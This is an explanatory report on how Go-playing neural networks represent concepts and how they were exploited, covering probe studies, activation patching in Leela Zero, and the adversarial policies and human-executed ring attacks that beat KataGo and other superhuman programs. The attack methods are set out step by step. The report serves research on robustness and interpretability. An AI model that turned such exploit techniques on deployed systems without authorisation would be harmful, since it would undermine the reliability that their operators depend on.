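The study probed two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at 1 kyu, just below the expert amateur grades. The other was ELF OpenGo, the self-play agent that beat four top professionals.

The score for each term is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random position with the label than to a random position without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Tomlin and colleagues report the score from the best layer:

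| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the four board patterns | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average of the 30 Go terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "Life" | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The board patterns were easiest to decode in early layers and the terms in later ones. Overall, the Go terms were clearly more predictable than the ordinary words. One exception was the ordinary word "opponents", which scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari", presumably because teachers tend to use it in certain kinds of position. So a high score does not mean that the network represents whatever the word refers to.

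The low scores for "alive" and "life", the terms most closely related to a group's safety, are also hard to interpret. Teachers often leave out what both players can see, and they mention things that never happened in the game. A probe for "alive" therefore predicts what a teacher would write about.

The eye label avoids this problem because it comes from the board, but it uses only a simple rule that an empty region surrounded by stones of one colour is an eye. This does not show whether the group is alive.

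The most surprising result may be how similar the two networks' scores are, given that one network plays like a good amateur and the other belongs to ELF OpenGo, a superhuman agent. Their scores for different words have a correlation of 0.97, and the averages differ by only 0.02. These probes barely detect whatever makes ELF OpenGo so strong.

Ladders were by far the hardest of the four board patterns to decode. Tomlin and colleagues also noticed that the imitation network often misplayed ladders, but they did not test whether this was connected to the difficulty of decoding them. A later study of another Go network traced how it evaluates ladders.

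### What a ladder requires

A ladder begins when the attacker puts a group in atari and the defender escapes by extending the group, which gives it two liberties. The attacker fills one, the defender extends again, and the stones zigzag across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group.

A single defending stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, can change the result. When the ladder reaches this stone, the defender connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with a string of weak stones. Whether to start a ladder can therefore depend on one distant stone, which makes ladders difficult for neural networks even though human beginners learn them quickly.

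Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, asked how Leela Zero accounts for the ladder breaker. KataGo would have been a poor choice for this question because its inputs already mark which stones can be captured in a ladder and which moves would catch an opponent in one (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Leela Zero receives only the stones from the last eight positions and whose turn it is. Its network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 grid of activations.

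### Editing Leela Zero's activations

Du generated 50 pairs of boards with a ladder under way and Black to continue it. Only one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. The policy head gave the ladder move a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network responds to the breaker even without search.

To find out which activations carry this information, Du used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the network into another. The procedure was:

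1. Run the network on the board with a breaker and save its activations.
2. Run it on the matching board without a breaker, but replace selected activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the probability of the ladder move falls.

The effect of a patch is

(log p₁ − log p₀) / (log p_b − log p₀),

where p₀ is the probability without a breaker, p_b is the probability with one, and p₁ is the probability after patching. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network responded as if the breaker were on the board.

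Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers replaced only 1,805 numbers but had an effect of 79.9%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Given the averages above, a 79.9% effect lowers the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%, with no change to the stones on the board.

This shows that Leela Zero's policy head causally uses information about ladder breakers. The replacement activations came from a real run on a nearly identical board, so they were less likely to put the network in a meaningless state, though combining two runs can still produce unusual activations.

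Du also found some channels that seemed to play out the ladder move by move, which suggested look-ahead inside the network, but patching showed that they had no causal role in its judgement of the ladder. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, and channel 118 reflected the ladder breaker about as early as this limit allows. Du concludes that Leela Zero judges ladders with simple heuristics and does not search internally.

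### What the ladder study left unexplained

Channel 118 seems to signal a stone in a certain direction, whether or not there is a ladder for it to break. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same, so the channel does not detect ladders. Some other part of the network must detect them, and Du did not identify it.

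It is also unclear how channel 118 gets its information. Du traced 154 layer-channel combinations that help produce it, but together they accounted for only about 40% of its effect. After the first five layers, the effect spreads through much of the network. Du decided that a full map would take too much computation and would probably be too large to interpret.

The detailed analysis covers one of the four diagonal directions in which a ladder can run. Two of Du's collaborators found similar early channels for the other directions, so the network appears to have learned the same rule separately for each direction, whereas a human player would learn it once and apply it to the others by rotating the board.

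Du used only two starting lengths for the ladders because Leela Zero judged shorter and longer ones much worse. For the longer ones, Du suggests that the network saw few examples in training, since strong players rarely play out a ladder when they can see the result. So Leela Zero has a concept of a ladder breaker and causally uses it in familiar positions, but the concept becomes unreliable when the ladder has an unusual length. It does not meet the standard of robust understanding, even without an adversary.

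### Explaining KataGo's evaluations from the board

Two other studies try to account for KataGo's evaluations without looking at activations. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, removed stones from the board and recorded how the value head responded. For stones a and b, they calculated

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅),

where v is White's advantage when only the listed stones from the chosen set remain. If I is far from zero, the two stones matter as a combination. The same idea extends to larger sets, and for ten stones there are 1,024 possible subsets to test.

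Only about 15–20% of the combinations of stones had a noticeable effect, and most of these involved many stones. Zhou and colleagues regard such large combinations as shapes specific to one position rather than reusable patterns. They attribute the size of the combinations partly to their method, because removing stones can leave one side with far more than the other, which rarely happens in KataGo's training games and distorts its evaluation. The large combinations are therefore only weak evidence that KataGo relies on memorised shapes.

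Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models write small programs that check whether a position has some property, called a motif. One motif compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. The researchers kept motifs that were true more often in winning positions, then tested whether these could explain why KataGo rates one move above another.

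For each pair of moves, the selected motifs were tested on 24 new positions: eight that follow the better move, eight that follow the worse one, and eight in which the better move was followed by a mistake. A motif should be true in the first group and false in the other two. Its score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups, so a motif that is always true can't score well.

The best average score in Go was 0.314, achieved with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same model scored 0.159 when asked directly for motifs, so the method helped. But answering at random would score about 0.35, because the lowest of three noisy results is usually below one half. The motifs contain some information, since each was chosen for being more common in winning positions, but they fall far short of explaining KataGo's choices in individual positions. As Press and Golubev note, the score doesn't measure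 whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning, so the study provides no evidence that the motifs play a causal role in its choices.

### No published probe for cyclic groups

None of these studies tested the concepts that matter most for the attack on KataGo: how many liberties a cyclic group (a ring of stones) has and whether it is alive. Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published study that probed a Go network for either concept. In the closest work, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on boards with an intact ring and on nearly identical boards with a broken one. They did not train a probe for either concept or edit the activations to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed.

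Du suggested that future work study liberty counting because it might explain the attack. In a comment on Du's post, Wu pointed to older reports of Leela Zero failing to detect that a large group was in atari. Wu takes these as a sign that such networks learn many overlapping heuristics rather than a correct general method of counting.

Wu also thinks liberties would be a difficult concept to probe. Strong players care about how many moves it would take to capture a group, which can differ from its literal number of liberties. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the attacker must first connect some stones. Wu recommends starting with eyes, because the network only has to count up to two.

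KataGo's inputs already mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so a probe that decodes these counts would show only that the network retained part of its input. A useful probe would have to predict larger counts, or whether the group is alive.

The tests by Chen and colleagues offer a template for the positions. They built 1,000 pairs of boards that differ only in the location of one stone, so that a particular move puts an enemy group in atari on one board but not the other. They tested a language model fine-tuned on Go, not a self-play agent, so their results provide little evidence about KataGo. The model classified the move correctly on both boards in 14.6% of pairs and predicted atari on both in 58.1%. It also recognised real ataris less often when the group was larger. Its accuracy fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more.

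The model's accuracy was much higher, at 72.7%, on the boards with a real atari alone, but the paired boards show that it was mostly responding to features the two positions share. The same design could be applied to rings, with pairs in which moving one stone changes the number of liberties or makes a living ring dead. A probe that had learned only what a safe group usually looks like would give the same answer for both boards in a pair.

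## How an adversarial policy beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness with rings by training a program to play against it and look for mistakes, not by using probes. Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang's team knows of nobody who had exploited the weakness earlier. Two other teams attacked AlphaZero-style Go agents at about the same time.

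### Two other attacks on AlphaZero-style agents

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained an adversary against DeepMind's reproduction of AlphaZero. They kept the victim fixed, which made it part of the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm could look for the best strategy against it.

The adversary played two versions of AlphaZero, each using 800 simulations per move. One had trained its value head on the final result of each game, and the other on the program's own forecasts 25 steps later. The second version won more than three-quarters of the games between them. The adversary beat this stronger version in about 40% of games and the weaker one in about 20%, so choosing between them by head-to-head results would have meant choosing the one that was easier to exploit.

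The adversary did much better when it trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, and then against AlphaZero with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of "around 90%". Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits is between a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman, so the result doesn't show whether the same attack could beat a clearly superhuman agent. Timbers and colleagues also don't describe how the adversary won its games.

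Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered positions instead of playing games. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that make no difference to who is winning. Let V(s) be the chance of winning for the side to move in position s, as judged by KataGo with 800 simulations. The altered position s′ had to satisfy

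|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1,

and the attack succeeded if the agent under test played well in s but chose a move in s′ that changed the chance of winning by at least 0.5.

The researchers found such a position in 13 of 19 games when they added up to two stones and KataGo used 50 simulations. The paper's summary gives a lower figure, 58%, which matches the result of a separate test of KataGo's forecasts. Three amateur players checked 100 examples from all the experiments and quickly agreed in 90% of them that the extra stones were meaningless. They could recognise the agent's move as a mistake in every example where it played without search, but in only 70% of those where it used search.

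Many of these mistakes seem to come from the record of recent moves, which is part of the network's input. In one example, changing which move came last made the network choose the right move again. Averaging its output over two different orders of the same moves cut the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58%.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic. To add the stones without changing whose turn it is, the attacker has to make KataGo play a pointless move or pass on its previous turn. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign instead. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a real game into such a position. Their examples are good evidence that the network's judgment can be fragile, but not that an opponent can exploit this.

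### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues had only "gray-box" access to KataGo, meaning they could run its network but did not use its weights. They couldn't start from a copy of KataGo, so they gave the adversary random weights. They also hoped that a random start would encourage the adversary to find weaknesses in KataGo instead of just becoming a better Go player. The adversary's network was small and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as the main KataGo network.

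Training followed KataGo's own method with three changes.

The adversary trained by playing against a frozen version of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's turns would have partly taught it to imitate KataGo.

The search also had to change. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find good replies. With enough visits, it values a position where the victim is to move at roughly

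min V(b),

the adversary's result V after whichever reply b is worst for it. That is a poor guide to beating an opponent with a blind spot. On the victim's turns, the new search instead picks replies at random according to p(b), the probabilities from KataGo's policy head. The value of the position is then roughly the average

Σ p(b) V(b).

Suppose the adversary can set a trap that only one reply escapes. If the victim finds that reply, the adversary loses (V = 0), and otherwise it wins (V = 1). An ordinary search values the trap at 0 and avoids it. If KataGo's policy head gives that reply a probability of 2%, the new search values the trap at 0.98 and chooses it.

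This models KataGo accurately when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it plays with search, because the search may find the saving reply. The researchers also built a more accurate version that runs KataGo's full search for each predicted reply. Running the search multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they used the faster version for training and for the main results.

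The last change was a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. An adversary starting from random weights would lose every game to the strongest KataGo and learn little. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak network and move on to a stronger one once it was winning more than half its games. It could learn something from its losses too, because it had KataGo's extra output heads, which predict details such as who will own each point.

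### The passing attack and the patch

Training the first adversary took only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest well-tested KataGo network, which played without search. Its strategy was to secure one corner of the board and leave stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The games against KataGo used a computer ruleset that counts nearly every stone left on the board as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stones border it. KataGo should therefore have captured the adversary's stray stones in its territory before passing. In 247 of 250 sampled games, it passed too early and lost. Just before the end of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over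 99.5% and its lead at about 135 points on average. The adversary won by an average of 86 points after passing to end the game.

Lan and colleagues dismiss this attack because KataGo would have won under the scoring people use. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and was set to play by them, with its options for human-style scoring turned off. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training games used rules of this kind. The losses are therefore real, but they come from a mistake about when to stop playing rather than about which stones are safe. A little search also prevents most of them. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had eight visits per move, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

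The team then patched KataGo with a rule that forbids passing while it has a legal move outside its own permanently safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the patched version. The patch barely affected KataGo's strength, and the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone and pass at the end of the game. The patched KataGo could not pass and had to move first. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat the patched version but not the original. Researchers therefore had to check any later success against the patched version against the original too.

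### From the patch to rings

The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, again starting from a random network. The curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used successively stronger KataGo networks without search. The rest used the strongest network with increasing search, from two visits per move to 131,072.

After about 220 million training steps, before it settled on rings, the adversary was winning by getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. KataGo often filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and the adversary then captured everything. The large group was sometimes a ring but more often not. This strategy worked well against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits, because KataGo could usually still save the group until just before the capture.

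From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to produce rings that were already lost several moves before the capture. The final version was trained for 545 million steps.

As the adversary got better at beating strong networks that played without search, it won less often against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks. The team's Go expert suggests that the weak network, like human beginners, plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and that some of these happen to save the group. The stronger networks play fewer such moves, which seems to have made them easier to trap.

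The researchers also tried simple programmed strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring the opponent's moves. None worked well against the patched KataGo, even when it played without search, so strange play alone is not enough. The adversary also needs room for a ring to win. It builds rings, and wins, only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### A game, move by move

Wang and colleagues published a detailed analysis of one game against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits per move. KataGo was Black, and the adversary was White.

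- **Move 9.** White has opened with poor moves. KataGo's forecast already gives Black a winning chance of over 90%, and a strong human would also have a large advantage here.
- **Move 20.** White starts the bait, a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and lets Black dominate the centre. The researchers suspect that this makes KataGo readier to ignore White's later moves there, because Black is already so strong.
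- **Move 74.** White begins to use the "dead" stones to help surround the black stones around them. The encirclement takes more than 100 moves. During this time Black's group in the top left becomes a ring, with the bait inside it and White's other stones closing in from outside.
- **Move 189.** This is Black's last chance. A simple move would save the ring and win the game by a huge margin, and someone who had played Go for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
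- **After move 189.** Black can no longer save the ring. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but neither KataGo nor a human could have recovered.

In games like this one, KataGo's forecast typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo has a winning position until its last chance to save the ring, and up to then its forecast fails only because KataGo does not play the move that keeps the win. After that, the position is lost and the high forecast is wrong. In some games the forecast also swings back and forth before settling on a loss, while the adversary's forecast changes much more gradually.

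### Results with and without search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 1,048 (100%) |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 1,007 (95.7%) |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 41 (82%) |
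| Original | 10 million | 50 | 36 (72%) |

The results against the original version rule out the patch as the cause, because they all come from a network that KataGo's developers had not yet trained on ring positions. They began that training in December 2022.

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. A 95% confidence interval for the final win rate is about 58% to 84%, so the true rate is very probably above one half, but the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. At 10 million visits, KataGo also had to run 1,024 search threads at once to finish games in a reasonable time, which made it somewhat weaker than it would have been with the same number of visits on one thread. Still, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many in its matches against professionals.

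The games tend to end in lopsided scores. In ten sample games at 4,096 visits on FAR AI's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes.

More search helps KataGo. The team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo's first choice was a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

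The final adversary partly makes up for this by setting deeper traps, which force the search to look further ahead before it can detect the danger. The expert counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to the earliest possible capture in two samples of 25 games. The average was 6.4 moves in the earlier adversary's games and 8.4 in the final adversary's wins against KataGo at 10 million visits.

In the most extreme test, the team took five random games that the adversary had won against KataGo with 1 million visits, and gave KataGo 1 billion visits at its last chance to save each game. It chose a losing move all five times. Five positions are too few to show that search would nearly always fail at this level, since the true failure rate could be as low as 48%. But 1 billion visits is about 100 times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, so more search is not a practical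 remedy for traps like these.

The adversary lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, but in five of them it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. Its search had wrongly modeled KataGo as playing without looking ahead. When the researchers had it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, though one needed 100,000 simulated visits per reply. Winning those five games would have given it 46 wins out of 50.

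### The cost of the attack

Training the final adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most 14% as much compute. The adversary played about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. It used much more compute per game because KataGo had to search heavily in each game late in the curriculum.

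An earlier version of the adversary used 7.6% of KataGo's compute and won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. An attacker satisfied with that win rate could have stopped at about half the final compute.

The small amount of compute used to train the adversary does not by itself prove that it exploits a specific flaw, because a more efficient method might produce a better Go player than KataGo with equally little compute. The adversary's results against people are better evidence.

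### A novice that beats a superhuman program

The team let the public play against the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White.

These games may slightly understate the adversary's strength, because its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would help much, since an adversary that beats one KataGo network often fails even against another KataGo network.

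Rating systems such as Elo have no place for a player like this. They give each player a single number and assume that the difference between two numbers predicts the result. A player who wins a share w of games should be rated

400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

points above the opponent. With w = 0.973, the adversary should be about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits. The researchers estimate that KataGo reaches about 4,500 points at only 512 visits, when the world's top player had 3,845. So the adversary's results against KataGo imply a rating above 5,100, over 1,200 points higher than any human, while its results against people make it a novice.

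The contradiction arises because the results are non-transitive, forming a loop as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such loops become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger, which would make a loop involving a program as strong as KataGo unlikely. This one exists because KataGo's skill at judging ordinary groups does not extend to rings, which a beginner may judge better.

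### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other Go agents at superhuman settings. It won eight of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits, and five of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted the opponent's moves. Even the best humans almost never beat these programs, so a few wins are notable for a novice-level player.

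The low win rates could mean that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo judge rings better than KataGo does, or that the adversary relies too closely on how KataGo plays while it builds the trap. Games played by people favour the second explanation. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy, without a computer's help, to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were playing with 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

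Pelrine's version of the attack has three stages. The attacker first sets up a small group that the program will surround, then surrounds the resulting ring, and finally makes the capture certain before the program defends. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the small group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. Completing the ring at move 95 was KataGo's best move, so avoiding rings altogether would sometimes have meant playing worse. KataGo's mistake was failing to defend the ring later.

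This is strong evidence that the weakness is general. A person who plays different moves against different programs can't be relying on exact sequences of moves that happen to confuse one network, as the adversary in principle could have been. Pelrine also had no access to the victims' weights or move probabilities, and had far fewer games to learn from than the adversary did.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on KGS and had no connection with the team. Pelrine also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would almost certainly beat any human or machine.

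The nine-stone game was harder to set up because the program's extra stones surrounded the bait from the start. By move 141 Pelrine had encircled the ring, but with so many gaps that the program could easily have made the ring safe or captured key stones around it. It did neither, and by move 227 it had lost the ring and resigned.

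## Why KataGo misjudges cyclic groups

KataGo usually judges large groups well, even ones that stretch across the board, so size alone doesn't explain its losses. The most detailed explanation comes from KataGo's developer, David Wu (polytope on the forum LessWrong), who suspects that the network learned to count liberties in a way that works for groups that branch like a tree but counts the same liberties several times when a group closes into a large ring.

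### Passing counts from stone to stone

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer computes the numbers for a point mainly from that point and its eight neighbours. A few operations also summarise the whole board, but detailed information about a distant stone has to travel one point at a time through dozens of layers. Wu compares this to the game of telephone. Training also adjusts each layer separately, so the network can't learn a single step and repeat it.

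Under these limits, a running total is a natural way to count liberties. If a stone has one liberty and the stones to its east have three between them, the total passed on to the west is four. In a branching group every route ends, so the totals that reach a stone from all sides add up to the right number. In a ring, a total can travel all the way round and return to stones whose liberties it already includes.

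Wu, posting as lightvector, had already given a simpler version in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. He described the rule as roughly to start anywhere in the group and walk along it in every direction, counting eyes or liberties until the group ends, which never happens on a large ring.

### A worked example

The example below illustrates the idea. Nobody has shown that KataGo uses this particular rule.

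Two groups of 16 connected stones each have four liberties in total. One group is a straight chain, and the other is the rim of a square five points wide. We number the stones in each group 1 to 16 in order, starting at one end of the chain or at a corner of the square. Stones 3, 7, 11 and 15 each touch one liberty, and no liberty touches two stones. L(i) is the number of liberties that stone i touches.

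The rule keeps two running totals for each stone, one from each direction. Both start at zero, and at step t they become

a(i, t) = L(i − 1) + a(i − 1, t − 1)

b(i, t) = L(i + 1) + b(i + 1, t − 1).

The estimate of the group's liberties at stone i is L(i) + a(i, t) + b(i, t). In the chain, nothing arrives from beyond the ends. In the ring, stone 16 is next to stone 1. The estimates at stone 1 are:

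| Steps | Chain | Ring | True number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

The chain's estimate reaches four and stays there. The ring's estimate is correct after eight steps, when each of the two totals has covered half the ring, but then it keeps growing. If a ring has T liberties, the estimate after k full laps is 2kT plus the stone's own liberties.

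Stopping after eight steps would not fix the rule, because it would make the estimate for the chain too low. The right stopping point depends on the length of the ring. A rule that works for every group has to track which stones or liberties it has already counted, which takes extra memory.

A real network could shrink or cap the totals, so its estimate might not reach 20. But even a small overcount can matter, because when two groups are trying to capture each other, the one with more liberties usually wins. If the ring has four liberties and the white group around it has six, the ring will normally lose, but an estimate of eight liberties for the ring would make it look like the winner.

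### Small rings and rare rings

The eight stones around a one-point eye also form a ring, but KataGo handles this shape without trouble. Wu points out that a few layers can cover such a small area, so the network can recognise the ring directly without keeping a running total. Small rings are also extremely common, and the network has to learn them to count eyes.

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games naturally contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the news.

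Even when a large ring appears, the wrong rule often gives the right answer because, as lightvector notes, many such groups really are alive. One reason is that a ring can turn false eyes into real ones. A false eye looks like an eye, but the owner will eventually have to fill it to keep the group connected. In a ring, the stones on either side of that point are also connected around the rest of the ring, so the owner may never have to fill it.

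Training therefore does little to replace a simple rule with a more complicated one. Wu is more than 70% confident that this combination of a convolutional network and scarce data is the main reason for the failure, even if the details of the counting rule are wrong.

### Tests on edited boards

A LessWrong writer objected that miscounting could not fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied in the same thread that this supports the hypothesis. If KataGo can handle inside liberties when there is no large ring, they can't be the cause of the error.

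Wu had also edited many positions that KataGo misjudged. The error disappeared when the surrounding group no longer formed a connected ring, even if it still completely surrounded the stones inside. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring. Wu didn't publish counts for these tests, but the tests are more informative than lost games because they change the suspected cause and leave most of the position unchanged.

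Wu also checked Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent program built on AlphaZero's method) by hand and found that all three badly misjudged rings. Humans have also used ring attacks successfully against programs other than KataGo, which fits this finding.

KataGo's input correctly marks groups with one, two or three liberties, including rings. Yet KataGo often still forecasts a win one move before a ring is captured, when the ring must already have very few liberties. So the network can apparently have the right count and still misjudge the ring. In a forum exchange with Spight, Wu (posting as lightvector) reported that giving a network liberty counts as input entirely removed its blind spots for liberty shortages, as far as Wu could tell, but rings appear to be an exception.

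The network may also overcount eyes. If it counts a ring's single eye twice, the ring appears to have two eyes and so looks safe. This might explain errors about rings with one eye, but not about rings with none. Another possibility is that a large running total computed in later layers outweighs the correct marks in the input. Nobody has tested either idea.

KataGo also has trouble with the liberties of groups that are not rings. Before Wang and colleagues' adversary settled on capturing rings, it beat KataGo playing without search by capturing other large groups that were short of liberties. Rings may be the most severe case of a more general weakness, and the hardest for search to correct.

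### Activations with the ring intact and broken

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside the network. They built three pairs of boards, each with an intact ring on one board and a broken or unfinished ring on the other:

- a simple position that they constructed, in which swapping the colours of two adjacent stones breaks a dead ring
- a position from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo, in which changing the colour of one stone breaks a dead ring
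- a position based on a game between the adversary and KataGo, in which moving one stone opens a ring that is alive

The two boards in each pair have the same living groups, liberty counts and best next moves, and their scores differ by at most one point. But many KataGo networks evaluate them very differently when the ring is dead. Since the liberty counts match, this is good evidence that the closed loop itself affects the evaluation, as Wu's hypothesis predicts.

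The researchers then ran the boards through the network without search and compared the activations layer by layer. At layer 26, a little past the middle of the network, two of the 256 channels, labelled M4 and K15, changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The change was fainter but still visible for the ring that was alive. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards and the researchers moved one unimportant stone, M4 and K15 did not stand out.

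The same two channels stood out when the researchers compared the attacked network, on the same board, with a later one that had trained on ring positions. Training changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

But the error probably starts before layer 26. Wang and colleagues compared nine networks from different points in KataGo's training, the last two of which had trained on rings. The newest network began to differ from the attacked one after about layer 11, and differed especially strongly around layers 21 and 22. Networks separated by a similar amount of ordinary training differed much less. The researchers therefore caution that M4 and K15 may not be the root cause.

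These results come from three pairs of boards and one control, and only two of the pairs contain a dead ring. They also don't show that the channels cause the error, because testing that would require an intervention.

M4 and K15 may carry KataGo's forecast rather than detect rings. Breaking a dead ring changes the forecast drastically, so any channel that carries it would also change. Such a channel would change less for the living ring, where KataGo really is winning on both boards, and hardly at all in the control. Training on rings would change it too, by correcting the forecast. M4 and K15 also switch sign depending on whose turn it is, as a forecast for the side to move would.

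A stricter control would use pairs in which moving one stone kills a large group that isn't a ring. If M4 and K15 responded just as strongly there, they would probably encode an estimate of safety or the result. To test whether the two channels help cause the error, researchers could copy their values from a run on the board with the broken ring into a run on the board with the intact ring, as Du did with ladder breakers in Leela Zero. If the forecast became correct, the channels would contribute to the error.

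### A Go network without convolution

All the programs known to be vulnerable to the ring attack were convolutional, though for two commercial programs this is only probable. To test whether convolution caused the vulnerability, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go agent with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional layers. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and each layer can combine information from patches any distance apart, so information doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

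The network had 16 layers and used the same inputs and output heads as KataGo. It learned from self-play, starting with a four-layer version whose games helped train an eight-layer version, and so on. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 processor.

The final agent was weaker than KataGo, but with 65,536 visits per move its estimated rating was 3,974, slightly above the highest human rating on record at the time, 3,877. It won two of three games against professionals. FAR AI's project page *Vision transformer* attributes the loss largely to a complicated opening pattern that had also troubled earlier Go programs.

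The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng's team then trained it further against the transformer, for the equivalent of 409 days on one processor. The new version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings. Kellin Pelrine, playing without a computer's help, also beat the transformer with a ring attack.

One game on the project page shows how persistent the error can be. The transformer captured the stones inside its ring on move 255, which would normally make the ring much safer. The adversary then built a second group inside the ring. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it on move 335.

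The transformer might have had too few layers. It can combine information from distant points, but it also has to identify which stones belong to the same group, which could take many steps for a long ring. Tseng and colleagues think a few more layers would make little difference, because the transformer was also highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, where rings are shorter. With 512 visits, it also misjudged a ring position they built on an 11-by-11 board. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

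For comparison, a small convolutional network was trained on self-play in the same way. The adversary that had trained against the transformer also beat this network easily, so its attack did not rely on a peculiarity of transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and stayed vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers resist ring attacks slightly better.

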